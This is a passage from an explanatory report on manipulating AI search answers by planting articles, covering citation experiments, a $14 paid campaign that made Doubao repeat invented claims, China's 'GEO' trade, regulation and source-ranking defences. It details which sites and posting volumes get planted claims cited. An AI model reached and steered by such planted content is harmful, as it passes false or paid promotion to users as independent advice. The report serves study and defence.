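| Subject | Services that cited an article | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers containing a marker, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages exclude services that never cited an article and, for the other services, the days before their first citation. Over the whole week and all ten services, 17.5 percent of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent contained a marker.

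ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity all cited the made-up concept. None of the four cited the made-up product, and only Perplexity cited the opinion. DeepSeek cited nothing. Liu and colleagues think existing coverage dilutes a new article's influence, which would fit the laboratory finding that models were harder to fool about phones than about restaurants. But they note that the three subjects also differed in other ways.

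The product result most closely resembles advertising. After the first citation, 31 of 85 answers cited an article about the product, but only four repeated one of its markers. Some of the others may still have recommended the product in general terms.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more made-up subjects, including products, foods and places, using one post on each of three sites. Nine of the ten reached at least one service. Markers appeared in 28.8 percent of all answers, so the first product's poor result does not mean that invented products generally fail.

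The site an article appeared on made a large difference to whether and when AI services cited it. For five pairs of matched articles about obscure places, the researchers put one article on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always showed up first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any service picked one up, and a self-hosted blog still had no citations after 40 posts and a week of waiting. Germain's personal website did much better, and the age of a site may explain part of the difference, because Guerra and colleagues also had less success with new domains that they left search engines to discover.

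AI services often cite sites that nearly anyone can write for. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 of the publishing platforms behind frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. The researchers did not buy articles in newspapers, so the study doesn't show whether a paid article would do better than a free post on Medium.

In a longer run, the researchers deleted all their articles on the eleventh day, but several services kept citing the deleted pages until the test ended four days later. A publisher that took down a misleading advertorial could likewise expect some services to keep citing it for days.

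### The Chinese trade in articles for AI systems

On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) exposed a commercial version of these tests on its annual consumer-rights programme. Reporters invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with features such as quantum-entanglement sensors. They put more than a dozen promotional articles about it through a system called Liqing GEO. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband, according to China Daily.

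China Media Project (2026) notes that the software was openly on sale. According to TechRepublic's *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI ‘Top Pick’*, the software produced and published expert reviews, industry rankings and customer feedback for the wristband. A hidden camera recorded the system's operator saying, "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]." CCTV did not name the two chatbots, and a single invented product can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

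The Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation published in June, found that the trade had survived the broadcast and that the publicity had brought it to more people's attention. Sellers now described their service as "source management" rather than as making a model recommend a product. They choose the AI services and questions that matter to a client, write and place articles, and then repeatedly ask the services those questions. They consider the job more or less done once the client's brand appears in the answers. Many clients are small or new brands that can't afford conventional advertising, and businesses selling health products and cosmetics are especially keen.

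An employee of one such company told the newspaper that the company used two main channels. It paid for placement on the websites of trade and local news outlets because, the employee said, models give established media more weight. It also used accounts on large web portals, which cost less and accept articles that news sites would reject. If the employee is right about the models, these companies are paying to benefit from the models' trust in outlets' names, which researchers have measured in the laboratory.

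One little-known liquor brand used small websites to announce that it had ranked first overall, ahead of the famous Moutai and Wuliangye. The newspaper reports that several AI services then listed it among China's top ten. Real brands may gain from the same methods as invented ones, but nobody tested what the services would have answered without the articles.

Liu and colleagues tested the service on a small budget. They invented a scientific imaging technique, posed as researchers seeking publicity for it, and paid a Chinese vendor $14. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms. An hour after that, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details, which no AI service had mentioned before the purchase. The accounts that published the posts had previously written about unrelated businesses, a pattern that platforms could look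 for. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it is little evidence of what $14 would achieve in a competitive market such as mattresses.

The researchers also identified 13 companies that advertised help with visibility in AI answers, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Most offered to monitor answers and write content, but only a few advertised posting that content across many sites. The English-language companies' starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Much of this business is ordinary marketing, and the survey does not show how much of it involves false claims.

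### How regulators and companies responded

China's market regulator opened an emergency response to the programme within a day (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*). China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, later made "AI data poisoning" a priority of a wider campaign against misuse of AI, according to the Beijing Youth Daily. In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO company 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000, for inventing rankings in bulk (ITHome, 2026, *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款*). China also has voluntary standards for the GEO industry, covering measurement, contracts, pricing and manipulation (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*).

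The law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that existing Chinese laws on advertising and unfair competition already cover invented rankings and fake expert reviews. A regulator need not prove that an AI system cited the material or that it fooled a customer. Such proof would be hard to get, since the same question can produce a recommendation one minute and none the next.

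They consider it legal for a company to publish true information, even repeatedly, in a form that AI systems are likely to pick up. The hard case is a company that pays for many articles that are not plainly false but together give a one-sided picture. Investigators would have to judge the campaign as a whole. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi suggest that clients and GEO companies keep records of what they published, where and when. Such records would also give researchers evidence of payment.

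AI companies have responded partly by ranking sources. An official of the China Advertising Association told the Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek puts government sites, central state media, authoritative institutions and brands' registered official websites in its top tier. Local and trade news outlets with official news credentials come next, and DeepSeek treats accounts without such credentials as high-risk. If this description is accurate, the ranking may help explain why DeepSeek cited none of Liu and colleagues' articles.

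These tiers would help much less against paid articles in real news outlets. They sort publishers by official status, and a model can learn little from that about who paid for a particular article. A sponsored feature in a local newspaper would fall into the second tier along with the paper's reporting, and a manufacturer's website would rank above both.

Some people in the Chinese news industry want the government to go further and draw up a whitelist of outlets that models should prefer. This would benefit news organisations commercially and give even more weight to state media, whose text already seems to influence models' answers about China.

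Liu and colleagues suggest that AI services should limit how much an answer relies on any one site and watch for batches of similar articles that appear at the same time. They have not tested either measure. A per-site limit would have done little against the campaign they bought, because the vendor spread its 13 posts across five sites.

### What promotional answers do to users

There is less evidence about users than about citations. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe research at the University of Michigan on adverts inside a chatbot's answers. They say that people are unlikely to notice such adverts, and that many participants reported that the AI had affected their decisions. The first finding is unsurprising, since few people recognise a sponsored article even when it is labelled. The second relies on people's own accounts of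 what influenced them, and they may overestimate or underestimate the effect. Comparing people's choices after answers with and without the advert would provide stronger evidence.

People who read an AI answer may also see less information about its source than people who read the original article. Bridgman and Owen asked four companies' models about 140 Canadian news articles with web search turned on. Of the answers, 52 percent linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. When the researchers explicitly asked for sources, 74 to 97 percent of answers named one. If an answer drew on a sponsored feature in the same way, most readers would not see the disclosure label or the newspaper's name unless they followed a link.

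In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recounts finishing an investigation for ProPublica and coming to believe that he had missed something major. AI search had been drawing on a fictional website that belonged to a real company. The phone numbers listed online for the supposed multinational oil storage business were the same as those of a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas. Professional scepticism helps, but it takes work, and someone choosing a vacuum cleaner is unlikely to check that carefully.

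### Adverts from the operator and promotion from sources

The Michigan research concerns adverts that a chatbot's operator puts into its answers, not promotion that a model picks up from web pages. An operator that sells an advert knows who paid for it and where it appears, so it can label the advert, keep a record for regulators and remove it at once. Liu and colleagues paid the vendor, not ByteDance, for the claims that Doubao repeated, and nothing in the posts showed ByteDance that anyone had paid. Requiring operators to label the adverts they sell would not have changed that answer.

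The effect on users could differ too. An advert from the operator may interrupt an answer with a product that fits it poorly. Promotion from a source arrives as part of the answer, often with a link to what looks like an independent article, so it might be more persuasive. But the model may compare it with other pages and reject it, whereas an operator can make sure that its advert appears. The Michigan findings are therefore only a rough guide to how people respond to a recommendation that began as a sponsored article.

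Operators can also favour their own businesses without selling an advert. In Liu and colleagues' data, 25.9 percent of Doubao's citations went to sites that ByteDance owns or is closely tied to, 13.5 times the share those sites received from other AI services. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4 percent of its citations to Baidu's sites, 13.7 times their share elsewhere. The figures don't show that either company set out to promote itself, since each may find its own sites easier to search. But a user who asks Doubao for a recommendation can't easily tell whether a ByteDance site appears because it had the best information or because ByteDance owns it.
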